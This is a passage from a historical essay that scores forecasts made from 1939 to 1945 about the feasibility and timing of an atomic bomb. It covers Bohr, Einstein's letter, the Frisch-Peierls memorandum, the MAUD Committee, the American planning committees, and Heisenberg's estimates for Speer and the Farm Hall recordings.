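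He then made the opposite error. In a letter of 5 February he speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen, "might very well blow itself to hell". A cube of natural uranium deuteride that size could not sustain a chain reaction, let alone explode.

Ernest Lawrence, also at Berkeley, was more restrained. He wrote to colleagues in February that the day of useful nuclear energy might be "not as far distant after all", while his staff looked for the neutrons it would require. In a letter of 25 January to the banker Lewis Strauss, Szilard doubted that a nuclear power source would pay, but thought fission might produce radioactive elements for medicine and, unfortunately, atomic bombs.

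George Pegram, the dean who oversaw physics at Columbia, told the US Navy in March that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive. He thought the chance was small but that somebody had to explore it. Rabi made the same point with his pneumonia example, but Pegram gave no number. Fermi then went to Washington to brief naval and army officers. The Navy was more interested in submarines that could stay underwater indefinitely than in bombs.

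Wendell Furry of Harvard tried to calm people at an American Physical Society meeting in Washington at the end of April. He agreed that a mass of pure uranium-235 a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but he thought this very unlikely and called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". He greatly overestimated the size needed, since a solid ball of uranium-235 a yard across would weigh about seven tons and the bare critical mass is roughly 50 kilograms.

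The sums on offer also give some idea of what people expected. The Navy set aside $1,500. In October Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution, whose laboratory had confirmed fission in January, advised a government committee against spending more than $15,000. Szilard asked the committee for $2,000 worth of graphite, and the Army's representative lectured him that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee eventually provided $6,000. A research director at Union Carbide said that he was "a gambling man" but could not gamble with his stockholders' money, and the company refused to lend any graphite. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

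### Bohr's argument about cost

Niels Bohr gave the best-reasoned argument against a bomb that year. In February, while visiting Princeton, he had worked out that slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235. On 16 April he discussed with Placzek, Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler and others whether anyone could build a bomb. (Wheeler, who recorded the conversation, dated it 16 March in another account.) Bohr said no, because a bomb would need a large amount of separated uranium-235 and he thought it preposterous to expect anyone to produce that much. "It would take the entire efforts of a country", he said.

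He had good reason for this. The two kinds of uranium differ in mass by only about 1 percent. The one isotope that laboratories could then buy in quantity was heavy hydrogen, which is easier to separate because it weighs twice as much as ordinary hydrogen. Nobody had yet separated enough uranium-235 even to check Bohr's theory. Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota did so a year later, but he produced only a tiny sample.

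Bohr's estimate of the effort was roughly right. The American project cost about $2 billion, on the order of a year's output in Denmark, Bohr's own country. For the United States, it was well under 1 percent of output during the war years, while military spending took more than a third at its peak. A large country could therefore make the national effort Bohr predicted without giving up much else.

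Bohr's conclusion that nobody would build a bomb also assumed that no country would pay for one. He had shown that a bomb would be expensive, but governments are much more likely to pay for an expensive weapon in wartime than in peacetime. Germany had occupied Prague in March, and many of the physicists around him expected war. Bohr could have made a better forecast by asking how likely it was that some government would believe in the bomb enough to spend that much, and what it would do if it feared that an enemy was already trying to build one. He also could not have known that plutonium would offer another route to a bomb.

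Two weeks after the conversation at Princeton, Bohr told the meeting in Washington that pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. He added that if a separation method proposed by Lars Onsager of Yale worked well, there might be enough uranium-235 to wreck the whole area of New York City. He was talking about what the laws of physics allowed, not what anyone would manage to do, so this was consistent with what he had said in private.

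### Einstein in March and August

Einstein was still doubtful in March. In a statement for his sixtieth birthday on the 14th, he said that results so far did not justify expecting any practical use of the energy from splitting atoms, though no physicist should lose interest for that reason. This was fair on the published evidence, but it was already out of date because Szilard and Zinn had seen the neutrons eleven days earlier and had not yet published. The Paris paper came out four days after his statement.

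In July Szilard and Wigner drove out to see Einstein on Long Island. By Szilard's account, Einstein had not heard of a possible chain reaction before, and he saw the implications very quickly. The visit led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt of 2 August 1939. Szilard drafted the letter, so its forecasts are at least as much his as Einstein's.

| Forecast in the letter | Wording | What happened |
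| --- | --- | --- |
| A chain reaction in a large mass of uranium | "almost certain", "in the immediate future" | First reactor after three years and four months |
| Extremely powerful bombs | "conceivable", "though much less certain" | First test after almost six years |
| A bomb too heavy to carry by air | "might very well" | A bomber carried the first one used in war |

The first forecast was correct, if three years counts as the immediate future, but it was more confident than the evidence justified. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and graphite from some suppliers would have absorbed too many to sustain a chain reaction. The second forecast is too vague to score.

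The third forecast was wrong. Szilard had thought since March that a bomb would "very likely" be too heavy for an aeroplane, and in the letter he imagined a ship carrying it into a port. Like most physicists then, he expected a bomb to need far more uranium than it did. The Hiroshima bomb weighed over four tons, but only about 64 kilograms of that was uranium. The error mattered less than it might have, because a bomb that could destroy a port was alarming enough to get Roosevelt's attention.

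### What the newspapers printed and what physicists expected

Newspaper readers in 1939 could learn that uranium might make a bomb. The *Evening Star* in Washington put fission on its front page on 28 January, but said the discovery had no significance for practical power at present. On 3 February, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that Rutherford and Millikan might have been wrong. Badash and colleagues found the first printed link between fission and explosives in an 11 February *Science News Letter* article that advised readers to ignore predictions of the world being blown to bits.

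The same article applied Rutherford's objection about wasted energy to neutrons, and *Newsweek* repeated Einstein's comparison of splitting atoms to shooting birds in the dark. Both objections were still reasonable in February, when nobody had shown that a chain reaction was possible. By late March, after experiments showing that fission releases neutrons had been published, *Newsweek* described an explosion that would make TNT "seem like firecrackers".

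Some reporters went much further than the physicists. On 5 May William Laurence wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles across. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about five square miles, well under a thousandth of that area. In July *Scientific American* more sensibly left open whether the discovery would be a curse or a boon, and suggested that the answer might come "in a few years".

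Open discussion continued after the war began in Europe. On 22 October, eleven days after Roosevelt heard about Einstein's letter, the *New York Times* published "Atomic Energy From Uranium", a column by its science editor, Waldemar Kaempffert, which Atomic Insights reproduces.

Physicists discussed bombs openly too, but Badash and colleagues conclude that most expected any application to come after the approaching war, and any weapon to be made by the next generation. They doubted that anyone could isolate enough uranium-235, or bring a critical mass together fast enough for it to explode. Part of the evidence comes from a questionnaire the historians sent in 1983 to 70 scientists who had been active in 1939. Only 37 replied, they were recalling events from more than four decades earlier, and anyone asked about moral objections to the bomb had a reason to remember it as having seemed remote.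 Still, what physicists did in 1939 also supports this conclusion. Fermi turned to studying cosmic rays, and the nuclear physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard the news from Oppenheimer and continued working on light elements.

They were nearly right about Germany, which surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. But the war against Japan was still going on, and most of the physicists who built the bomb had expected to leave that work to their successors.

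## Odds and dates inside the Allied projects, 1939 to 1945

After the discovery of fission, British and American officials had to decide how much to spend on uranium research, so they asked scientists whether a bomb was possible and when it could be ready. The scientists often answered with a date and sometimes with odds, which makes their forecasts easier to score than earlier ones. The Trinity test of 16 July 1945 is the natural event to score them against.

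### British odds in 1939

Henry Tizard, the British government's most influential adviser on air defence, reportedly put the odds against a uranium bomb at 100,000 to 1. According to later accounts, G. P. Thomson, a Nobel laureate in physics at Imperial College London, gave useful power about an even chance and a bomb a far smaller one. If Tizard meant a bomb in the coming war, his forecast gets a logarithmic score of −11.5, while a flat denial gets −4.6 at worst.

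Tizard probably did not mean the figure of 1 in 100,000 literally. In May 1939 he met Edgar Sengier, whose company owned the uranium mines of the Belgian Congo, and warned him not to let the ore reach an enemy. Officials don't usually give such warnings about a risk that small.

Winston Churchill, then out of office, wrote to the Air Minister on 5 August 1939, three days after the date on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. He worried that Hitler might bluff with talk of a uranium bomb. Advised by the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, Churchill wrote that the discovery would lead to nothing on a large scale for several years. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, six years later.

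Churchill was right about the timing, and one of his reasons was good. Only a rare part of natural uranium was useful, and extracting it would take years. But he also expected any uranium bomb to be weak. He thought the uranium would heat up and blow itself apart mildly before much of it had reacted, so the bomb might be no more powerful than ordinary explosives. That was a sound objection to a bomb using slow neutrons, which take so long to reach the next nucleus that the uranium has time to expand and stop the reaction.

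### From tons to kilograms

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated the critical mass of uranium oxide at about forty tons, or twelve with a surrounding layer to scatter neutrons back in. No aircraft of the time could have carried either amount. A few months into the war, Otto Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, argued in a review for the Chemical Society that a superbomb would be prohibitively expensive, if not impossible. He then worked out with Rudolf Peierls how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

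The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* considered only fast neutrons, which could split uranium-235 directly once the uranium-238, which slows them and absorbs many, had been removed. Frisch and Peierls assumed that almost every collision would cause fission, so a neutron would travel only about 2.6 centimetres before splitting a nucleus. They calculated a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres. A ball of uranium with that radius is about the size of a golf ball and, at the density they used, weighs about 600 grams.

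They also dealt with the problem of the bomb blowing itself apart. By their estimate, the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second. Eighty doublings would then take about a fifth of a millionth of a second. They calculated the energy released before the uranium flew apart as

E = 0.2 × M × (r/τ)² × (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of the ball, r its radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the four billionths of a second. The last factor is zero for a ball of exactly the critical size, so a bomb has to be well above it. For a ball of twice the critical radius, weighing 4.7 kilograms, the formula gives about a tenth of all the energy that fission could release. Frisch and Peierls compared a 5-kilogram bomb to several thousand tons of dynamite.

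Frisch and Peierls estimated a critical mass about eighty times too small. They greatly overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so their critical radius for a bare sphere was about a quarter of the true value of 8.5 centimetres. The error in the mass was far larger because mass grows with the cube of the radius. But the true critical mass, about 50 kilograms, is still light enough for an aircraft to carry and small enough for a factory to produce.

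The change mattered for predicting dates because a bomb could be ready only when enough uranium-235 had accumulated. A plant producing one kilogram a day would take 11 days to make the 11 kilograms that British scientists soon settled on, but 27 years to make ten tons.

Frisch himself went from one extreme to the other within months. He and Peierls wrote in the less technical part of their memorandum that separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. They were arguing that Britain could not wait until Germany had a bomb before starting work, and they did not forecast when Britain would have one. Even so, the Americans took more than two years to separate enough uranium after approving full-scale plants.

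### The MAUD Committee and its doubters

The British government set up a committee code-named MAUD, under Thomson, to examine the idea. In its July 1941 report, the MAUD Committee (1941) recalled starting "with more skepticism than belief". The members now thought a bomb containing 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. Imperial Chemical Industries, after consulting an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, thought a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943.

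The first test came eighteen months after that. The committee had assumed that "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" would arise. Large engineering projects usually run into such difficulties, so the assumption excluded the most likely cause of delay. The committee also accepted an estimate that working out how to fire the two pieces of uranium together would take one or two months. Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, opened in April 1943 and did not settle the design of its uranium gun until February 1945.

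MAUD's estimate looks more accurate when measured from the date the plants were approved. The committee allowed two years and five months from its report. According to Atomic Archive's chronology, Roosevelt approved detailed production plans on 28 December 1942, two years and seven months before Trinity. But the Americans had already been working on development for a year by then, and they spent far more than MAUD had proposed. The committee estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost £5 million, about $20 million at the time. The American diffusion plant, which used the same basic method, cost about $500 million.

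Patrick Blackett, the physicist who had discouraged Szilard in the 1930s, was the only member of the committee to reject its timetable. He did not believe Britain could build a bomb by 1943 and wanted to involve the Americans before going further. Britain never built a plant during the war, so he was right on both counts. The US Department of Energy's history *Manhattan Project* (2010) explains that Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival.

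Lindemann passed the committee's conclusions to Churchill, now prime minister, on 27 August 1941. He wrote that the people working on the problem put the odds at ten to one on success within two years. His own odds were somewhere between two to one against and even money.

| Forecast of a bomb by August 1943 | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, as reported by Lindemann | 91 percent | 0.83 | −2.40 |
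| Lindemann, even money | 50 percent | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Lindemann, two to one against | 33 percent | 0.11 | −0.41 |

The table is slightly unfair to the experts, who presumably assumed that the government would fully back the project. But they were overconfident even on that assumption, since the United States gave its project full backing and still needed more than two years after approving the plants. Lindemann may also have shortened their timetable a little, since MAUD had said the end of 1943.

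Lindemann recommended going ahead despite his doubts, because he thought it would be unforgivable to let Germany get a bomb first. The MAUD report also argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be without such a weapon. Both arguments are about as strong at odds of 33 percent as at 91 percent, so Churchill could reasonably have made the same decision whichever odds he believed.

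On 24 September 1941, a government scientific panel that had reviewed MAUD's report estimated that a bomb would take two to five years. The Trinity test came three years and ten months later, a little past the middle of that range. This was the best British forecast of the war, but Churchill had already approved the project at the end of August.

### American estimates in 1941

In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences asked a group of physicists to judge the military value of fission. Arthur Compton reported their conclusions in May 1941 in *Report of the Uranium Committee*. They were mainly interested in a controlled chain reaction, which they gave "better than even chances" and thought might come within eighteen months. The Chicago reactor first ran eighteen and a half months later.

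The committee was less successful at picking the method. Fermi gave the mixture of uranium and carbon an even chance of working, up from the 10 percent he had given a chain reaction in 1939. Compton and his colleagues thought beryllium and heavy water more promising, but recommended going ahead with carbon because it was available immediately. The Chicago reactor used more than 350 tons of carbon, in the form of graphite, whereas the committee had expected to need at least 120.

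On weapons, the committee gave three earliest dates:

| Use of fission | Earliest date given in May 1941 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radioactive material dropped on enemy territory | 1943 | Nobody used it in the war |
| Power for submarines and other ships | Three years after the first chain reaction | The submarine *Nautilus* sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, after twelve years |
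| Bombs | 1945 | First test in July 1945 |

These dates are less impressive than they look, because "hardly before 1945" is also compatible with 1960. Compton did add that luck might shorten the times but that later dates were more likely. The committee also got the date for bombs nearly right without knowing how small a bomb could be. Its members described the explosive as a material that fissions on capturing slow neutrons, and had not yet taken in the British work on fast neutrons.

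MAUD's findings reached Washington that summer. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, discussed them with Roosevelt on 9 October and, according to Atomic Archive, stressed how uncertain the predictions were. He also asked Compton for another report, this time on bombs alone. Compton's committee now included engineers, among them Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories and the chemical engineer Warren Lewis.

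In the resulting report of 6 November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) called an explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The Academy wrote that with "all possible effort", the government could expect a significant number of bombs within three or four years. The Trinity test came three years and eight months later, and the United States dropped two bombs the following month.

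The committee gave a much wider range for the critical mass, from 2 to 100 kilograms. Nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure how readily fast neutrons split it, so the committee worked out two cases. It used an equation of the same form as Szilard's from 1934, in which the critical radius depends on how far a neutron travels between collisions and how far it travels before capture.

If fast neutrons split uranium-235 readily, the distances were 2.3 and 7 centimetres, which gave a radius of about 7 centimetres and a mass of 26 kilograms. If they split it only a sixth as often, the mass was 720 kilograms. A thick layer of material that scattered neutrons back would halve the radius and so cut the mass to an eighth, or about 3 kilograms in the first case and 90 in the second. Allowing for measurement errors gave roughly the published range. The committee thought the smaller figure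 more probable, but uranium-235's true tendency to split lies between the two cases.

### Optimism in 1942

Roosevelt approved the November report in January 1942, after the United States had entered the war. On 9 March, Bush told him that a bomb would apparently be more powerful than previously thought and need less material, but that the schedule was unchanged (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

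The predicted dates soon moved earlier. On 23 May the chemist James Conant, Bush's deputy, met the heads of the competing research programmes. According to the Nuclear Museum, they informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, and possibly by the start of that year. The first bomb was not ready until July 1945.

The programme chiefs knew more than Compton's committee had known six months earlier, in November, but they made a worse forecast. One likely reason is that each was asking for money to develop his own method. Conant told Bush that without a green light for "everybody's hopes and ambitions", some disappointed people would take their case elsewhere. Compton's committee had less at stake in any one method, although Ernest Lawrence, who was developing one, also sat on it.

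The planners also underestimated how much material a bomb would need. In June 1942 the official estimate was 5 to 10 kilograms. By December it had risen to about 15 kilograms for the critical mass and 25 for an efficient bomb, so the planners had to enlarge the plants.

| Date | Estimate of the uranium-235 needed |
| --- | --- |
| March 1940, Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg critical mass; 5 kg for a powerful bomb |
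| July 1941, MAUD Committee | 11 kg |
| November 1941, National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| June 1942, American project | 5 to 10 kg |
| December 1942, American project | 15 kg critical mass; 25 kg for an efficient bomb |
| August 1945, amount in the Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg |

The comparison is rough, because the Hiroshima bomb was an inefficient design and its uranium was only about 80 percent pure. Even so, the wide range from November 1941 is the only one of these estimates that includes the amount used, and the later, more precise figures were no more accurate.

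### The graded chances of December 1942

Two weeks after the Chicago reactor ran, the committee in charge of the American project sent Roosevelt the war's most careful forecast. Bush chaired this Military Policy Committee, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, sat on it. In their *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), they began by writing that nobody could predict when production would reach one bomb a month. They then gave the chances, on the condition that the project got the highest priority for materials, equipment and staff:

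| Production at one bomb a month begins | Chance in the committee's words | A reasonable reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1 June 1944 | "an extremely small one" | 1 to 5 percent |
| Before 1 January 1945 | "somewhat better" | 5 to 25 percent |
| By the end of June 1945 | "a good chance" | 60 to 80 percent |

The committee thought that without that priority no one could predict a date, and it warned that the delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort.

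The first bomb was ready 16 days after the last of these dates. The project exploded two more in early August and had the plutonium for another later that month, so it reached the planned rate almost as soon as it produced its first bomb. None of the three events happened in time. If we read their chances as 3, 15 and 70 percent, the average Brier score is 0.17. If the last deadline had been the end of July, the score would have been 0.04. Moving that deadline by one month changes the score a great deal, but we would judge the forecast good either way.

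The committee's summary gave a worse forecast. It left out the odds and put the start of production at "about the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945", which was about six months too early. The planners were also working towards enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945, but they had not completed a bomb by the end of June.

The committee, a panel of engineers reviewing the project, was more certain about the physics than about the schedule. It reported that competent physicists gave uranium-235 at least a 95 percent chance of exploding, and that only a critical mass, estimated at 13 kilograms, could give greater certainty. The 95 percent forecast gets a logarithmic score of −0.05. The committee was less sure about plutonium and wrote that there was still a chance it would not explode at all.

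It also expected a reactor that produced substantial heat "within a few months", but the first one, at Oak Ridge, did not start until November 1943. Its forecast of the economics of nuclear power was better. The committee warned that power might not be especially cheap, because the high cost of the plant would offset the savings on fuel, and construction is still the main cost of nuclear electricity. It thought the first uses might come in places without coal, oil or water power.

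### The last schedules

By August 1944 Groves was promising the army's Chief of Staff a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. In April 1945 he again gave a date of about 1 August in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, and expected a second bomb before the end of the year. The uranium bomb was ready on time, and only bad weather delayed its use until 6 August.

He had more trouble with plutonium. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for a gun design. The neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces were fully together, and the bomb would fizzle. Compton's committee had analysed this danger for uranium in 1941. It calculated that the parts of a 7-kilogram bomb might have to come together within two ten-thousandths of a second.

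Los Alamos had to switch to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Groves admitted in April that scientific difficulties had ended his hope of an implosion bomb by late spring. He now expected a test in early July, and the Trinity test took place on July 16.

Here are the main forecasts of the first bomb made between 1941 and 1945:

| Forecast | Date or range | When the first test came |
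| --- | --- | --- |
| Compton's committee, May 1941 | Hardly before 1945 | July 1945 |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Material ready by the end of 1943 | 18 months late |
| Experts reported by Lindemann, August 1941 | Within two years | 23 months late |
| British review panel, September 1941 | Two to five years | Within the range |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Three or four years | Within the range |
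| Programme chiefs, May 1942 | Six bombs by July 1944 | A year late for the first |
| Military Policy Committee, December 1942 | Good chance by the end of June 1945 | 16 days late |
| Groves, April 1945 | Test in early July | About a week late |

In 1939, most of the insiders who were wrong had underestimated the bomb. After the calculation by Frisch and Peierls, every wrong forecast in the table was too early. The eight forecasts are not independent, since the forecasters read each other's reports. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the calculation removed the main reason for thinking a bomb impractical, and forecasters could not yet see the engineering difficulties that would take up the next few years.

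In the statement he prepared for the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Churchill wrote that few scientists in 1939 would have predicted a bomb by 1945 (Directorate of Tube Alloys, 1945). He was right, but by the end of 1941 two official committees had given date ranges for a bomb that included 1945.

### Why the later forecasts were good

By late 1941 Compton's committee had a known reaction, several methods for separating uranium and a rough idea of the quantities needed. It could therefore estimate how long the plants would take to build, much as an engineer would for a new kind of refinery. In the 1930s Rutherford, Bohr and Szilard had to guess whether some undiscovered reaction would release atomic energy, and nobody had a way of putting a date on that.

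The forecasters were much worse at picking the method. In November 1941 Compton's committee considered the centrifuge and diffusion through porous barriers "definitely adequate" for separating uranium. A year later the project had cut the centrifuge back to limited research. At that point the reviewing engineers gave diffusion the best overall chance. They did not consider Lawrence's electromagnetic method a practical military solution, and it would have needed at least 22,000 cells to produce a kilogram a day.

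The project built the electromagnetic plant anyway, on a smaller scale, and that plant did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It received partly enriched uranium from the gaseous diffusion plant, which started late because of trouble with its barriers, and from a plant using liquid thermal diffusion, a method the committee had not chosen in 1942. The Trinity and Nagasaki bombs used plutonium.

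Pursuing several methods at once reduced the risk that these mistakes would delay the bomb. If three methods each have an even chance of working in time, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. The actual methods were not fully independent, because an error in the estimated critical mass would delay every uranium method. Conant recognized in May 1942 that if he put everything into a single method and chose badly, there might be no bomb at all.

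Money did as much as physics to keep the forecasts accurate. The early cost estimates were far too low:

| Estimate | Cost | Actual cost as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | $80 million to $130 million | 15 to 25 |
| Military Policy Committee, December 1942 | $400 million | 5 |
| Actual cost | About $2 billion | |

On an ordinary project, an overrun of that size would have caused years of delay or led to cancellation. Roosevelt's government paid the extra cost, and according to Time the project eventually hired 125,000 people. Compton's committee had made its forecast of three or four years conditional on "all possible effort", and the government met that condition. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* traces the commitment to December 1941, when officials judged the chance of a bomb in the present war good enough to justify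 an all-out effort. Officials used the forecasts to decide how much to spend, so the forecasts helped bring about the result they predicted.

Britain had much of the same knowledge as the United States but far less money. It decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, when everyone knew that a bomb would work and several British scientists had helped design the American ones. It tested its first bomb five years and nine months later, in October 1952. That was more than twice as long as the United States had taken from approving the plants to the Trinity test.

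## Forecasts made outside the Allied projects, 1939 to 1945

Physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union read the same papers on fission as British and American physicists until 1940, when the Americans began to withhold new results. After that, physicists outside the Allied projects had to judge the prospects of atomic energy without Frisch and Peierls's calculation or news of the Chicago reactor, although Soviet spies soon obtained much of the Allied work.

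### German interest before 1942

In June 1939, Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Otto Hahn's institute in Berlin, published an article in *Die Naturwissenschaften* on whether nuclear energy could be put to technical use. He calculated that the energy in a cubic metre of powdered uranium oxide could lift a cubic kilometre of water 27 kilometres into the air. His figure is about right, because splitting every atom in the powder's roughly 3.5 tons of uranium would release about 290 quadrillion joules, and lifting the water takes about 265 quadrillion. Flügge gave no date for practical use, and he thought the measurements were still too uncertain to show that a chain reaction would work.

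In April 1939, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Ministry. They said nuclear physics might produce an explosive far stronger than any other, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. Soon after the war began, the army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin (Mark Walker, *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, 2005).

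Some evidence of what the German scientists expected comes from conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded in 1945 at Farm Hall, an English country house where ten of them were interned. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, Erich Bagge recalls Hans Geiger saying at a September 1939 meeting that they had to go ahead if there was "the slightest chance" of success. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker answers that half the people there were against it.

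German theorists made quick progress. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist still in Germany, reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium with heavy water or very pure graphite, and that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an enormously powerful explosive. In July 1940 Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor would also produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could be used in the same way as uranium-235.

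German Army Ordnance first asked for a timetable in December 1941, as the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. A February 1942 report estimated that a bomb would need about 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. This range was close to the one the US National Academy of Sciences had given three months earlier, and it included the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. Army Ordnance decided that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project to a civilian research council.

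### What Heisenberg told Speer

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, became interested in the spring of 1942, when a general told him that scientists were on the track of a weapon that could annihilate whole cities. He heard Heisenberg lecture in Berlin on 4 June and asked him about bombs. In *Inside the Third Reich*, Speer (1970) recalled Heisenberg's discouraging answer that nothing in theory stood in the way, but the technical groundwork would take years. Heisenberg gave a different account in a 1967 interview taped by Ermenc, *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*.

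| Source | Years | What they referred to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speer, on June 1942 | Two at the earliest | Technical prerequisites for producing a bomb |
| German History in Documents and Images, on June 1942 | Three to five | A German bomb with the resources available |
| Heisenberg in 1967, on what he could tell the government | About five | A German bomb |
| Heisenberg in 1967, on the answer given to Field Marshal Milch | At least two | An American bomb |
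| Heisenberg in 1967, on what the physicists privately believed | At least three or four | An American bomb |
| Speer, on autumn 1942 | Three or four | Any result he could count on |

The passages Walker quotes from the lecture give no number of years, so these figures depend on later memories. HistoryNet argues that Heisenberg's two years were for building large cyclotrons to extract uranium-235, and that a bomb would have taken longer. Speer may also have mixed up two answers, since Heisenberg remembered telling Milch that the Americans could not have a bomb before the summer of 1944, then two years away.

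Heisenberg recalled telling Milch that the Americans could not have a reactor before the end of 1942. This recollection is suspiciously accurate, since the Chicago reactor ran that December. The text of his lecture to Speer's group is better evidence of what he thought. In it he said that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and warned that atomic energy might suddenly play a decisive role if the war with America lasted several more years. The warning was sensible, but he did not say how likely this was.

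Speer asked the physicists what they needed, and they requested several hundred thousand marks, small amounts of metal and a bunker. He was annoyed at how little they wanted and suggested one or two million marks. At the official exchange rate, two million marks was about $800,000, and the United States spent some 2,500 times as much on its project. In the autumn Speer abandoned the effort to build a bomb because he was sure the war would be decided within three or four years. He kept a small programme to develop a reactor that might power submarines.

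Roosevelt had received almost the same estimate from the National Academy in November 1941, and he decided to go ahead. The United States could afford the project and expected a long war. Speer's reasoning was also sound, since Germany surrendered about two and a half years after he abandoned the bomb project. His later guesses are less useful. He wrote that Germany might have had a bomb in 1945 if it had given up everything else, but a page later he wrote that 1947 was the earliest it could have had one.

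### Error, caution or reluctance

Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied investigation of the German project, blamed its failure on incompetence. According to The New York Review of Books, he later withdrew his claim that Heisenberg did not know the difference between a bomb and a reactor. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) lists later writers who read the evidence similarly, including the physicist Manfred Popp, who argued in 2016 that the Germans did not know how to build a bomb.

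Some evidence suggests that Heisenberg was wrong about how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that after Hiroshima, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he used to say a bomb needed very little. Heisenberg improved his calculation over the next week, but it was still inaccurate. The physicist Klaus Gottstein, who knew Heisenberg and defends him, writes that Heisenberg never calculated a precise critical mass during the war.

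But a large error in the critical mass would not explain an estimate of three to five years. If Heisenberg had thought a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, he should have told Speer it would take decades. According to Physics Today, Heisenberg's lecture of February 1942 also described the physics of a bomb accurately in all essentials. Its one mistake was about reactors, which he thought would stabilize themselves at a high energy.

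Heisenberg blamed another mistake for the slow progress on reactors. Walther Bothe's measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs was too high, so the Germans relied on scarce heavy water. According to Walker, however, Wilhelm Hanle found that Bothe had not allowed enough for impurities. Army Ordnance accepted that very pure graphite would probably work, but thought purifying it would cost too much.

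Other writers believe that Heisenberg gave a discouraging estimate on purpose. The journalist Thomas Powers portrayed him in 1993 as the man who denied Hitler the bomb. Heisenberg said in 1967 that he and his colleagues had deliberately asked Speer for little money because they feared being ordered to build a bomb. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied at once that he did not believe it, and Bagge later called it absurd to say this of anyone but Weizsäcker. Walker finds that Heisenberg never slowed the research, though he could have pushed harder for weapons.

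Caution explains more of the evidence. Heisenberg admitted in 1967 that the German physicists had also been thinking of their own safety, because thousands of people might have worked on a bomb for nothing. Bagge said at Farm Hall that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all its physicists would have had their heads cut off. Heisenberg's doubts also seem to have been sincere. Gottstein cites a private letter of October 1941 in which he called large-scale destruction with atomic energy "Phantasterei", or imagination run wild, except perhaps in the distant future. Even if he might have played down secret work in a letter, he had little reason to ridicule it.

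Neither the German physicists nor the American programme chiefs gave unbiased forecasts. A German physicist who was cautious, or reluctant to build a bomb, would tend to overstate to Speer how long one would take. The American chiefs were competing for money, which gave them an incentive to promise a bomb sooner, and the forecast they made in May 1942 was a year too early.

### The disbelief at Farm Hall

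On the evening of 6 August 1945, Hahn told the other scientists at Farm Hall that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing". In the excerpts printed by Physics Today (1995), he suggests that some "dilettante in America" was bluffing. Hahn said he had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. Kurt Diebner, who had run the project for the army, had always thought that one bomb would take two years. Weizsäcker said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish one during the war.

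Heisenberg also said that about a year earlier someone from the Foreign Office had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction". He was right about Dresden, because the Americans had no bomb until July 1945, but his disbelief after Hiroshima was a serious mistake.

The recordings are imperfect evidence. According to Physics Today, the British transcribed only the parts they thought important and reused the discs, and most of the German wording is lost. The scientists had also heard very few details that evening. Walker attributes much of their confusion to this lack of detail and to a desperate wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them.

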